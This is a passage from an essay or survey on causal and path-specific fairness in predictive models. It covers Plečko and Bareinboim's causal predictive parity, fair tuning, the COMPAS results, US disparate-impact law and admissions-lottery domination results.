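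Chiappa's method also left large differences between people in this simulation. Chikahara and colleagues attribute this to its assumption of additive noise, which their equations violate by multiplying the omitted factors by the applicant's qualifications. But in those equations being a man still adds the same amount to everyone's mediators (one child and three units of strength), so a residual correction with the right coefficients would have worked. The fitted latent-variable model may be at fault. Chikahara and colleagues also averaged over 5 random draws per person, where Chiappa used 500. On simulated data that satisfied the additive-noise assumption, both methods came close to individual fairness, and both were 72.5% accurate, compared with 80.0% without a constraint.

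### Tighter bounds from background variables

More recent work shows how to make such bounds less wasteful. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, estimate the share of people whom a treatment makes worse off along the direct pathway,

$$P\big(Y(1,M(0)) < Y(0,M(0))\big),$$

and the corresponding share for the indirect pathway. These shares also depend on two outcomes that nobody can observe together, so only bounds are possible. Yan and colleagues compute the bounds separately for people with the same background and then average them. They prove that the result is never wider than a bound computed from the whole population at once.

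The hiring model that treats the two background groups differently shows how much this can help. Over all applicants α = β = 0.5, so the PIU could be anything from 0 to 1. Both shares are 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the PIU must be zero within each group. A penalty built this way would not punish a model for using background variables that A does not affect, but it could still punish one for using mediators. Yan and colleagues measure harm but do not train a predictor, although they suggest choosing policies that maximise the average benefit under a limit on harm. They also cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2023) that applies path-specific counterfactual fairness to recommender systems.

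In their simulation, the average direct effect was clearly positive, at 1.15, but the direct pathway made 41% of people worse off. The tightest possible bounds on that share were 22% and 45%. They also give an example with two equal groups. In the first, the direct pathway harms everyone and the indirect pathway makes up for it. The reverse happens in the second, so nobody's final outcome changes. A predictive model can likewise be counterfactually fair over all pathways together and still treat every person unfairly along one of them.

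With real data, the bounds can be too wide to be useful. Yan and colleagues analysed an American experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. The offer improved adults' mental health on average, but they estimate that it left between 32% and 46% of adults worse off through routes other than neighbourhood poverty, or between 27% and 54% after allowing for sampling error. Their estimates for harm through neighbourhood poverty itself run from 4% to 94%. A training method that had to keep the upper end of such a range near zero could do little except treat everyone alike.

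## The view that allowed pathways must be preserved as well

All the methods described so far restrict only the effects along unfair pathways. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) object in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* that an allowed effect can then take any value, so training will set it to whatever value gives the best accuracy. When the hiring firm left sex out of the inputs, for example, the direct effect went to zero, but the advantage men got through experience alone grew from 3 points to 3.59.

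Their remedy is to constrain every pathway. Along an unfair pathway π, the effect on the prediction must be zero, as before. Along an allowed one it must equal the effect on the real outcome:

$$\mathrm{PSE}_\pi(\hat Y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \pi \text{ is unfair,}\\ \mathrm{PSE}_\pi(Y) & \text{if } \pi \text{ is allowed.}\end{cases}$$

They call the condition on allowed pathways causal predictive parity.

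Suppose the hiring firm objects only to the direct pathway. It can fit the model with sex among the inputs and then replace each applicant's sex with the average value, 0.5. This gives 0.5 + 1.5M + L, which has no direct effect and keeps the other three effects at their real size. Its squared error is 1.25. Leaving sex out and refitting gives a lower error, about 1.06, because the refitted model uses experience and test scores as proxies for sex.

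### The direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap

Plečko and Bareinboim use a simplified graph called the standard fairness model. It has the sensitive attribute A, mediators M, an outcome, and background variables that may be correlated with A but are not affected by it. For example, white and non-white defendants in a county may differ in age even though race does not affect age.

In this graph, the gap between the two groups' average predictions is the sum of three parts:

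$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= E[\hat Y(1, M(0)) \mid A{=}0] - E[\hat Y(0) \mid A{=}0],\\
\text{indirect} &= E[\hat Y(1) \mid A{=}0] - E[\hat Y(1, M(0)) \mid A{=}0],\\
\text{spurious} &= E[\hat Y(1) \mid A{=}1] - E[\hat Y(1) \mid A{=}0].
\end{aligned}$$

The direct part takes the people in group 0 and switches A only where it enters the prediction itself. The indirect part then lets their mediators respond to the switch as well. For the spurious part, both groups have A set to 1, so whatever difference remains comes from their backgrounds. (Plečko and Bareinboim define the indirect and spurious parts with the opposite sign and subtract them.)

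The spurious part is not an effect of A, so methods that limit only causal effects do not constrain it. A court may still have to decide whether a risk score is allowed to reproduce it. If there are no unrecorded confounders, all three parts can be computed from ordinary data, for both the prediction and the real outcome.

### Statistical parity and predictive parity

Statistical parity requires predictions to be independent of A. Predictive parity, an equally common criterion, requires people with the same prediction to have the same average outcome, regardless of group. A predictor that has learned the true average outcome for every combination of inputs automatically satisfies predictive parity. The two criteria cannot both hold unless the outcome is unrelated to A, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that there are several irreconcilable kinds of fairness.

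Plečko and Bareinboim argue that the criteria are two ends of one scale. They show that any violation of predictive parity is the sum of two terms. In the hiring example, the unconstrained predictor gives some men and women a rating of 12, and both groups' actual ratings average 12. If the men were women, their ratings would average 9, so being male adds 3 points. But the men needed less from their omitted factors to reach a prediction of 12, and this difference contributes −3 points. The terms cancel, so predictive parity holds. A designer can't change the first term, which describes how managers behave. The second depends on the predictor, and it cancels the first only if the predictor reflects the effect of sex on ratings.

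They conclude from this that predictive parity requires the prediction to carry the same effects as the outcome, while statistical parity requires it to carry none. Choosing which pathways to allow then gives a range of criteria, from statistical parity if none are allowed to predictive parity if all are.

The second half of this claim needs qualifying, because matching the average effects does not by itself produce predictive parity. In the hiring example, the crude predictor A + M has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 2, just as the real ratings do. Yet among applicants with the same prediction, men's real ratings average 4.5 points below women's, because the predictor gives experience too little weight and ignores the test. The claim holds for the most accurate predictor that meets the constraints, which is the unconstrained predictor when every pathway is allowed.

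### Checking the COMPAS score

For each part of the gap that the user has classed as allowed, the resulting test compares the effect on the prediction with the effect on the outcome. For every other part, it compares the effect on the prediction with zero.

Plečko and Bareinboim applied this to the COMPAS data with race as A (white or non-white), age and sex as background, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators. They imagined a court that lets a score reflect differences in age and sex but not the direct or indirect effects of race. To build a score this court would allow, they used a program called fairadapt to adjust the data before training. The table gives each part in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers mean a higher risk for non-white defendants.

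| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reoffending | −0.08 ± 2.59 | 5.06 ± 1.24 | 3.17 ± 1.53 | 8.15 |
| Northpointe's predictions | 6.00 ± 2.96 | 7.73 ± 1.53 | 3.75 ± 1.58 | 17.48 |
| Adjusted predictor | −0.72 ± 1.11 | 0.25 ± 1.98 | 2.75 ± 1.22 | 2.28 |

Northpointe's predictions fail on the direct and indirect parts, and the adjusted predictor passes on all three. Passing means only that no violation was detected in the data. The adjusted predictor's indirect effect could still be as large as 2 points.

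The comparison with actual reoffending helps address the earlier doubt about whether the direct effect of race on this score runs through information that the causal graph omits. If that information predicted reoffending well, race should have a similar direct effect on reoffending itself. No such effect appears here, though the interval is wide. Nabi and Benkeser found a direct effect of 4.4 points in predictions of reoffending, but prior convictions were their only mediator, so some of the effect they counted as direct may count as indirect here.

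The table also shows what the extra requirement can detect. If the court had allowed the indirect pathway, a rule that restricts only unfair effects would permit Northpointe's 7.73 points. Causal predictive parity would compare them with the 5.06 points in the actual records, and that comparison suggests that the score enlarges the effect by about half. The two intervals barely overlap, and Plečko and Bareinboim do not test this difference. Some of the excess may come from turning risks into yes-or-no predictions. If one group's risk is 45% and the other's is 55%, a cutoff at 50% turns a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap.

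They then trained predictors under four choices of which parts to allow. Allowing neither the indirect nor the spurious part gave the smallest gap between groups and the largest violation of predictive parity. Allowing both gave the largest gap, the smallest violation, and the most accurate ranking of defendants. Allowing the spurious part made little difference, so on these data the results depend almost entirely on whether the indirect pathway is allowed.

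### Business necessity in US law

Plečko and Bareinboim call the allowed pathways the business necessity set, after a concept in US employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court extended it to disparate impact, which occurs when practices that are neutral on their face disadvantage one group more than others. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. An employer could defend such a requirement only by showing that it served a business necessity.

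Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991, and a case now has three steps. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can answer that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Plečko and Bareinboim map direct effects onto disparate treatment, the law's term for treating people differently because of their group, and indirect effects onto disparate impact. The match is weaker at the third step of disparate impact analysis, where the law favours an alternative that works as well and has less disparate impact. A predictor violates causal predictive parity when group membership has a smaller effect on its predictions along an allowed pathway than on the recorded outcomes, even if it predicts almost as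 well.

The statute is still in force in 2026, but the federal government has largely turned against it. According to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its offices in September 2025 to close every investigation based on disparate impact by the end of that month. Workers whose charges relied only on that theory received letters allowing them to sue on their own.

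The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on June 9, 2026, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The office considers the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they can make an employer liable for unequal effects regardless of its likely intent. It wants the law to cover only practices that suggest intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless irrational or arbitrary.

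If courts adopted this reading, almost every mediator an employer uses would belong to the business necessity set. The hiring firm's entrance test would probably qualify, and a predictor would then have to reproduce the test's whole effect, whereas a stricter reading might require that effect to be zero. The office also argues that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. By that logic, an employer who trains a model to remove an indirect effect of race might be breaking the law.

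An opinion of this kind does not change the statute. Ogletree, an employment law firm, points out that no agency can repeal the three-step test, and HR Law Watch (2026) adds that employers remain liable under Title VII and under state and local laws. Husch Blackwell, another law firm, reports a warning from former officials that employers who rely on untested selection methods can still face private lawsuits and state enforcement. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that disparate impact law is one of the few existing checks on automated hiring. Burrows thinks the law applies the right test to any screening tool, which is whether the tool measures what the job requires.

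More changes may follow. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines for employers. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about admissions to four selective middle schools in Maryland. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, describes the issue as whether a group claiming that a race-neutral policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. The case is not about employment, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect how the doctrine works in employment cases.

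### What each pathway costs in accuracy

A business necessity defence often turns on how much an employer would lose by giving something up. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim try to measure this for each pathway. Let S be the set of pathways whose effects must be zero, and let Ŷ^S be the most accurate predictor that meets this requirement and matches the real outcome along all the others. The path-specific excess loss is the increase in prediction error when the set grows from S to S′:

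$$\mathrm{PSEL}(S \to S') = E[\ell(Y, \hat Y^{S'})] - E[\ell(Y, \hat Y^{S})].$$

Adding pathways one at a time gives a series of excess losses, which sum to the total because each step begins where the previous one ended. But the excess loss from a pathway depends on when it is added. The table shows this for the squared error in the hiring example, where the firm uses only linear predictors and removes the whole direct effect (1 point) and the whole indirect effect (2 points).

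| Order of removal | Cost of the direct effect | Cost of the indirect effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct first | 0.25 | 2.31 | 2.56 |
| Indirect first | 1.25 | 1.31 | 2.56 |
| Average | 0.75 | 1.81 | 2.56 |

Removing the direct effect increases the squared error five times as much if the indirect effect has already been removed, because a further error in the same direction adds more when the prediction is already off. The paper's own linear example also has this interaction, but the printed formula halves it. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all possible orders of removal and prove that the result equals the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a total among those who contribute to it.

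They also record how much each removal narrows the gap between the groups' average predictions. Dividing the average reduction by the average excess loss gives what they call the causal fairness/utility ratio. In the hiring example, the ratio is 1/0.75 ≈ 1.3 for the direct effect and 2/1.81 ≈ 1.1 for the indirect one, so removing the direct effect narrows the gap slightly more for the same excess loss.

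All this requires a separately trained predictor for every set S. Plečko and Bareinboim train neural networks on the prediction loss plus a penalty:

$$E[\ell(Y, f(Z))] + \lambda \sum_{\pi} \big(\mathrm{PSE}_\pi(f) - t_\pi\big)^2 ,$$

where the target t_π is zero for pathways in S and the real effect PSE_π(Y) for the rest. In their experiments the sum runs over the direct, indirect and spurious parts.

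The program sets λ by binary search. It trains a network with λ in the middle of a range and tests on separate data whether each effect differs significantly from its target. If any does, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. The user doesn't have to guess λ, but the strictness of the constraint depends on the amount of evaluation data. With a few hundred people in the evaluation set, the tests would miss violations that they would detect with fifty thousand, so the search would settle on a weaker penalty.

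Plečko and Bareinboim tried the method on three data sets, each with an invented team that has to choose a predictor.

The task was to predict salaries from 2018 US census data, with sex as the sensitive attribute A. Removing the indirect effect increased the error most. Removing the direct effect narrowed the gap substantially with a small increase in error. It had the best ratio of gap reduction to added error, so the team removed only the direct effect.

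On COMPAS, removing the indirect effect of race narrowed the gap by 5 points but lowered the ranking measure for defendants by the 12% mentioned earlier. Removing the spurious effect narrowed the gap by 3 points and lowered the measure by 6%, a slightly better ratio. The team proposed removing the spurious effect together with the direct effect, which could be removed with almost no loss.

On credit card data, the task was to predict default, and A was again sex. The direct and spurious parts were close to zero. Removing the indirect effect lowered the ranking measure by 5% and narrowed the gap by 1.5 points. The team kept the unconstrained predictor because a consultant considered the use of customers' spending behaviour justified.

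The COMPAS result is the opposite of the one in the earlier paper, where the imagined court allowed the spurious part and prohibited the indirect one. The ratio counts any narrowing of the gap as a gain in fairness, even along pathways that a court has accepted, so it can inform a decision about business necessity but can't replace one. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. This is partly built in, because no constrained predictor can match the records better than the best unconstrained one. The size of the loss of accuracy has to be measured, and for the direct effect it was small in all three data sets.

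### Age and other continuous attributes

For attributes such as age, Edström and colleagues restate both requirements in terms of derivatives. Their condition for unfair pathways is the zero product of derivatives mentioned earlier. For a pathway A = V₁ → V₂ → … → Ŷ with n variables, it is

$$\prod_{k=2}^{n} \frac{\partial f_{V_k}}{\partial v_{k-1}} = 0 ,$$

for every value of A and of the omitted factors, where f_{V_k} is the structural equation of V_k. They call this statistical parity in derivatives.

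Their version of predictive parity compares the prediction algorithm with the process that generated the data. At every arrow of an allowed pathway, the two must respond equally to a small change:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \tilde v_{k-1}} E\big[\tilde V_k \mid \text{causes} = p\big] = \frac{\partial}{\partial v_{k-1}} E\big[V_k \mid \text{causes} = p\big] \quad \text{for all } p .$$

The variables with a tilde are the algorithm's versions, which may be the same as the recorded variables. If the algorithm generates only the final prediction, the condition applies only to the last arrow. For example, one more prior offence must raise the predicted risk by as much as it raises the real risk, for every kind of defendant.

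This is much stricter than matching averages. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that some predictor meets their requirements for every choice of allowed parts. Edström and colleagues prove that theirs can be impossible to meet. If A → Y is unfair and W → Y is allowed, a suitable predictor exists only when

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial w\, \partial a}\, E[Y \mid \text{causes of } Y] = 0 ,$$

which means that the effect of W on the outcome must not depend on A. The reason is simple. A predictor that ignores age has to give a prior offence the same weight at every age. If an offence really adds 6 percentage points to the risk at age 25 and 2 points at age 60, no single weight is right for both. When the condition does hold, the average outcome splits into a part with W and a part with A, and the designer can fix A at any constant in the second part.

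Even when the condition fails for the outcome, it can hold earlier on an unfair pathway. In that case, an artificial mediator that does not respond to A can solve the problem. In one of their examples, the algorithm predicts the mediator from a background variable alone. This removes the influence of A, but it also discards the information specific to each person's mediator. The same kind of loss weakened Nabi and Shpitser's predictor.

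For cases where no predictor meets both requirements, Edström and colleagues offer a compromise that they call fair tuning. They train an unconstrained neural network f_U, copy it, and continue training the copy f on the loss

$$E\big[(f - f_U)^2\big] + \lambda_N \big\lVert \nabla_N f \big\rVert + \lambda_A \big\lVert \nabla_A f - \nabla_A f_U \big\rVert .$$

Here ∇_N f contains the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the inputs on unfair pathways, and ∇_A f contains the derivatives with respect to the inputs on allowed pathways. A larger λ_N removes more of the unfair influence, and a larger λ_A preserves more of the allowed influence.

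They compared this with two alternatives. One, following Kancheti and colleagues (2022), uses only the λ_N penalty. The other, following Lindholm and colleagues (2022), trains with A as an input and then replaces everyone's value of A with the average, as the hiring firm did with sex. The simulations used 500 pairs of training and test sets at each of six noise levels, with 1,000 records per set.

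In the linear simulation, Y = −A + Z + W plus noise, and A affects W. The λ_N penalty alone removed the direct effect of A, but the weights on W and Z fell from about 1 to about 0.5. Exact least squares would give 0.4 for W and 0.8 for Z. The constraint shrank the allowed effect of A through W, whereas it enlarged an allowed effect in the hiring example. The direction depends on whether the unfair and allowed effects have opposite signs. Fair tuning kept the allowed weights closer to their true values but predicted somewhat less accurately. Inserting the average also worked well.

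In the other simulation, Y = A × Z × W plus noise, so the two requirements conflict. Increasing both penalties reduced the unfair influence but did not bring the allowed influence closer to its true value. Inserting the average of A performed badly because that average is zero, so the product becomes zero and everyone gets about the same prediction.

On COMPAS, Edström and colleagues treated the direct effects of race, sex and age as unfair and their effects through prior offences and charge degree as allowed. The table gives averages over 1,000 resampled data sets. Its last two columns measure the remaining unfair influence and the distortion of allowed influence, and zero is best in both.

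| Method | Accuracy | Ranking (AUC) | Unfair influence | Allowed influence distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 69% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Fair tuning, λ_N = 10, λ_A = 10 | 66% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Fair tuning, λ_N = 10, λ_A = 1 | 65% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| λ_N = 10 only | 64% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Average inserted | 63% | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

Preserving the allowed influence did not reduce accuracy compared with the other constrained methods. The drop in ranking performance from 0.75 to 0.69 is probably due more to age and sex than to race, whose direct effect Plečko and Bareinboim could remove with almost no loss.

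Fair tuning does better in the last column partly because that column measures distance from the unconstrained network, which the λ_A penalty reduces and the other methods do not account for. If the unconstrained network gives prior offences the wrong weight, fair tuning reproduces the error.

Derivatives also worked poorly for the two-valued attributes. A neural network accepts any number as input, so Edström and colleagues measured its slope at 0 and 1. With both penalties at 10, the slope for race was only 0.02, but switching race from 0 to 1 still changed the network's output by 0.08, more than a quarter of the original 0.29. For sex, 0.11 of the original 0.38 remained. The network had become nearly flat at 0 and 1 but still rose between them. For such attributes, Edström and colleagues recommend constraining the difference between the outputs at 0 and 1.

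### Whether matching the records preserves past injustice

One objection is that the records used to define the "real" effect may themselves result from injustice. In their COMPAS analysis, for example, Plečko and Bareinboim attribute the link between race and criminal records to possible bias in policing and criminal justice, and they interpret the indirect effect of 5.06 points on reoffending as a sign of real-world bias. Yet if a court allowed that pathway, their rule would require a risk score to reproduce all 5.06 points, and a score that reproduced only 3 would fail.

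Supporters of this view would answer that a pathway which carries injustice does not belong in the business necessity set. Society and the law decide which pathways belong in the set, and the effect of any excluded pathway must be zero. This works if the whole pathway is unjust. Prior convictions are harder, since they may reflect both how a person behaved and how closely the police watched the neighbourhood. A rule that either removes a pathway's effect or preserves all of it can't separate the two. A more detailed graph could, but only with data on policing that the COMPAS records lack.

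Their other defence is that matching the effect in the records prevents a model from amplifying a disparity along an allowed pathway, as Northpointe's score may do. But preventing amplification only requires an upper limit, so the constraint could be an inequality that allows the model's effect to be smaller than the effect in the records but not larger.

The best argument for a lower limit on an allowed effect is that weakening the effect can be unfair to individuals. A predictor usually weakens it by giving less weight to the mediator for everyone. If the hiring firm halved the weight of experience to shrink men's advantage, a woman with ten years of experience would see her lead over a man with two fall from 12 points to 6. She would have a legitimate complaint if experience makes people better at the job. Edström and colleagues' linear simulation shows that constraining only the direct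 effect can cause this kind of loss unintentionally.

Whether it does depends on the outcome variable. Suppose a year of experience adds 1 point to an employee's real performance, but managers, who tend to have long careers themselves, reward it with 1.5 points in their ratings. Men's two additional years are then worth 2 points in performance and 3 in the ratings. Causal predictive parity requires the model to reproduce the 3-point difference, and the ceiling permits it. No one can detect the error from the data, which contain only the ratings. Burrows's question about screening tools, whether they measure what the job requires, would have to be asked about the ratings before anyone trains a model to match them.

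## The view that pathway constraints are the wrong target

So far the dispute has been about which effects of the sensitive attribute to constrain, and for whom. Other critics reject the whole approach. Some argue that the constraints lead to decisions nobody would choose, and others that sex and race have no separate direct effect for a constraint to remove.

### Admitting students to a limited number of places

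Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, study decisions instead of predictions. A college can admit at most a fixed share of its applicants. It knows each applicant's characteristics x, here race and a test score, and its rule gives an applicant with characteristics x a chance d(x) of admission. The value of admitting that applicant is

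$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{minority}],$$

where the last term adds λ for applicants from an underrepresented minority. People may disagree about λ, which measures how much they value diversity relative to graduation, but nobody's λ is negative.

A rule is Pareto dominated if the college has the resources to adopt another rule that at least one person prefers and nobody likes less. It is strongly dominated if everybody prefers the other rule.

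Suppose 100 majority and 100 minority applicants compete for 100 places at a college. Of these, 60 majority applicants and 40 minority applicants have high test scores. If admitted, high scorers have an 80% chance of graduating and low scorers have a 40% chance.

| Admissions rule | Minority students | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 40 | 80 |
| Separate cut-offs (45 high scorers from the majority; 40 high and 15 low scorers from the minority) | 55 | 74 |
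| A 50% lottery for everyone | 50 | 60 |

The separate cut-offs strongly dominate the lottery, with five more minority students and 14 more graduates. Neither of the first two rules dominates the other. Someone who cares only about graduation prefers the highest scores, and someone with a λ above 0.4 prefers the separate cut-offs.

Nilforoshan and colleagues define path-specific fairness by the condition

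$$E[D_\pi \mid W] = E[D \mid W].$$

D is the decision about a person, and D_π is the decision the same person would get if their race were different along the unfair pathways only. The condition must hold among people who share the characteristics W. If W is everything the college knows, the average decision has to stay the same for each kind of applicant, while if W is empty, only the overall average has to stay the same.

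### Why almost every fair rule is dominated

Their main theorem covers any W with at least two values. For almost every population, every rule that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly dominated.

The argument starts with the rules that are not dominated, which must admit the most promising applicants in each group first. Otherwise the college could swap a less promising student for a more promising one of the same race, which would raise the number of graduates without changing diversity. So each undominated rule has one cut-off per group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other. But fairness imposes at least one condition for each value of W. The college might meet one condition by choosing its cut-offs well, but it could meet a second only by coincidence, and a slight change in the population would undo that.

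"Almost every" has a technical meaning here, as when we say that a dart almost never hits the exact centre of a target. To prove the result for path-specific fairness, Nilforoshan and colleagues keep everyone's actual characteristics fixed and change only the counterfactual ones. Two populations can therefore have identical records and efficient rules, yet the same rule can be fair in one and unfair in the other.

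The problem also affects non-causal constraints such as equalized odds, a common criterion that requires equal error rates across groups. The same proof covers it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) restates the conclusion for both causal and non-causal definitions, but qualifies it with "typically".

### When only a lottery is fair

The result is more extreme when W is everything the college knows. Suppose the applicant with the highest chance of admission could have had any score if her race were different. Fairness requires her chance to equal the average chance over those possible scores in the other group. Because her chance is the maximum, the average can equal it only if everyone in the other group has that chance too. The same comparison in the other direction shows that everyone in her own group must also have it. The college therefore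 has to hold a lottery that ignores test scores and race.

If the college also knows applicants' ages, and race does not affect age, a fair rule can use age. It still cannot use test scores, so the college would select students by age alone.

Nilforoshan and colleagues state the lottery result for a college that accepts direct use of race and objects only to a pathway from race through schooling to the test. Their proof, however, switches the race that the committee sees as well as the score. That step is valid for counterfactual fairness, which covers all pathways. If the committee may use race directly, the argument applies only within each group, and the college can run two lotteries with different odds. In the example, it could admit 40% of the majority and 60% of the minority, which would give 60 minority students and about 59 graduates. Separate cut-offs would still dominate this, with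 60 minority students and 72 graduates, so the main objection holds even when the college can consider race directly.

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them from the minority, to a college with places for half. Minority applicants have fewer educational opportunities, which lowers both their preparation for college and their test scores. About 68% of majority applicants and 50% of minority applicants would graduate if admitted. With λ = 1/4, the researchers computed the best admission rule under each of several causal definitions of fairness. The fairness conditions are mostly linear in the chances of admission, so standard optimisation software can find these rules. In every case, some other rule produced more graduates and admitted more minority students. Under counterfactual and path-specific fairness, the best rule was a lottery that gave every applicant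 a 50% chance of admission.

There is an exception when a different race would change every applicant's score by the same c points. Cut-offs c points apart then satisfy counterfactual fairness, and the college can rank applicants as usual. The linear hiring example has this form. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare in practice.

As with the two equations for experience, data cannot show whether the effect is uniform. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers people with two potential scores, one for each group. The scores follow a joint normal distribution, and no data can determine their correlation ρ. Suppose the college admits the top half of each group. If ρ = 1, everyone would hold the same rank in the other group, so switching race changes no decisions. If ρ = 0.99, switching race changes about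 4.5% of decisions, which violates the fairness condition. For any ρ below 1, only a lottery satisfies that condition.

Two populations that no experiment could distinguish thus lead to completely different rules, even though the cut-offs treat applicants almost equally well in both. This is a stronger objection to demanding exact equality for every kind of applicant than to limiting the influence of race. A college that tolerated a few changed decisions could keep its cut-offs in either population.

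*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) describes another case where exact fairness leaves nothing to optimise. Fairness here requires both equal treatment and equal outcomes when a person's group changes. With two treatments, such a policy exists only if the treatments do not both favour the same group, and then there is at most one. Suppose a person would do two points better in group 1 than in the other group under the first treatment, and one point worse under the second. Giving the first treatment with probability one third makes the outcomes equal, whether or not that treatment is best for anyone.

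### What the domination result depends on

The theorem does not cover a bound on the overall average effect, since W then has only one value. Nilforoshan and colleagues nevertheless apply it to Nabi and Shpitser's method. A single average condition can fix the college's one free choice and still allow efficient rules, but whether it allows them depends on the pathways.

If the college objects to every pathway, the average condition in the example requires equal admission rates for both groups. The college can meet it by admitting 50 high scorers from the majority, and 40 high scorers and 10 low scorers from the minority. This rule yields 76 graduates, 16 more than the lottery, and no other rule dominates it.

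If the college objects only to the pathway through the test, the average effect depends on how it treats majority applicants with high and low scores. Because fewer minority applicants have high scores, the effect is zero only if a majority applicant's score makes no difference to their chance of admission. The college can still rank minority applicants by score. It can then expect at most about 70 graduates, by admitting 60 randomly chosen majority applicants and the 40 high-scoring minority applicants. Admitting the highest-scoring applicants first gives the same diversity and 80 graduates, so an average constraint can also lead to a dominated rule.

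The theorem also assumes that few applicants tie exactly in value. If many do, the college can choose among these equally valuable applicants in whatever proportions fairness requires. Nilforoshan and colleagues construct a case with counterfactual equalized odds, a related criterion, in which an efficient fair rule exists even when the population changes slightly.

A more practical assumption is that the college may set a different cut-off for each race. The US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard in 2023, which makes separate cut-offs unlawful for most American colleges. No rule that ignores race dominates the lottery in the example. Moving ten places from low scorers to high scorers gains four graduates but loses two minority students, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it.

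Finally, the people whose preferences define domination care only about graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong for a student to lose a place because of how race affected their schooling has a preference about the process, which no value of λ can express. That person may knowingly accept fewer graduates. The theorem describes what they give up, which is a lot in the example.

Nilforoshan and colleagues want the college to state its values openly in the utility function and then choose the best rule without a fairness constraint. They admit that it is hard to estimate the effects of decisions and to find out what people want. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows another difficulty. For fairness measures that compare how much different groups benefit from decisions, the efficient rules are again separate cut-offs, but some select the people below the cut-off. Efficient rules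 can therefore also give individuals something to complain about, because a decision maker would prefer less promising people to more promising members of the same group.

### Learning decisions under pathway constraints

Nabi and colleagues tried to find good decisions that satisfy the constraints. In their child-protection example, they consider it clearly unfair for a family's race to directly affect whether a hotline sends a caseworker, but they allow race to affect that decision through behaviour that predicts abuse. They also consider it unfair for race to affect whether the authorities separate a child from the family, either directly or through the hotline's decision. The constraints therefore apply to both decisions and outcomes.

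After fitting a model of the fair world, the method applies a standard technique such as Q-learning. For a single decision, Q-learning fits a regression that predicts the outcome of each option, then picks the option with the better prediction. For a series of decisions, it works backwards from the last, assuming at each stage that the best later choices will be made. The resulting rule cannot use people's actual race or mediators.

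In the synthetic test, the constrained rules kept only a little over half of the improvement that unconstrained rules made on the existing decisions.

Child protection was only an illustration, and the real-data experiment used COMPAS. Nabi and colleagues took 5,278 Black and white defendants and assumed that courts detained the 28.9% with risk scores of 7 or more. The data do not record how good or bad a decision was, so they invented a utility. Detaining someone costs 1, releasing someone who does not reoffend gains 1, and releasing someone who does reoffend costs θ. Releasing a defendant is then the better choice if the risk of reoffending is below

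$$\frac{2}{1+\theta},$$

which is 67% at θ = 2 and 50% at θ = 3.

Between these two values, the constrained and unconstrained rules differed, and both detained fewer people than the courts did. For most values of θ, the racial gap in detention was smaller under the constrained rule than under the unconstrained one, but it did not close. Above θ = 3, both rules detained more people than the courts did. The choice of θ, which has nothing to do with fairness constraints, therefore determined whether the "optimal" policy was more lenient or harsher than existing practice.

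The constrained rule could use only age and sex, each reduced to two values, so it distinguished at most four kinds of defendant. Within the same age group and sex, it treated someone with no prior convictions the same as someone with many. The domination argument therefore applies, as it does to the college that selects by age. A court could detain as many Black defendants and as many white defendants as the rule did, but choose those at higher risk within each group, which would prevent more offences. The remaining racial gap must come from differences in age and sex between the groups, since the rule used nothing else about a defendant.

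Nabi and colleagues can answer that biased policing may have shaped the recorded outcomes, a possibility that Nilforoshan and colleagues' framework leaves out. If so, some of the offences that the dominating rule "prevents" are really differences in policing. The strength of this answer depends on how biased the records are, which neither experiment measures. It also supports correcting the outcomes, but not ignoring a defendant's convictions.

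### Whether sex can be separated from its effects

Nilforoshan and colleagues mostly take the effect of race as given and object to the consequences of removing it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that causal graphs misdescribe what sex and race are. Kohler-Hausmann had made a similar argument about race in a 2019 law review article.

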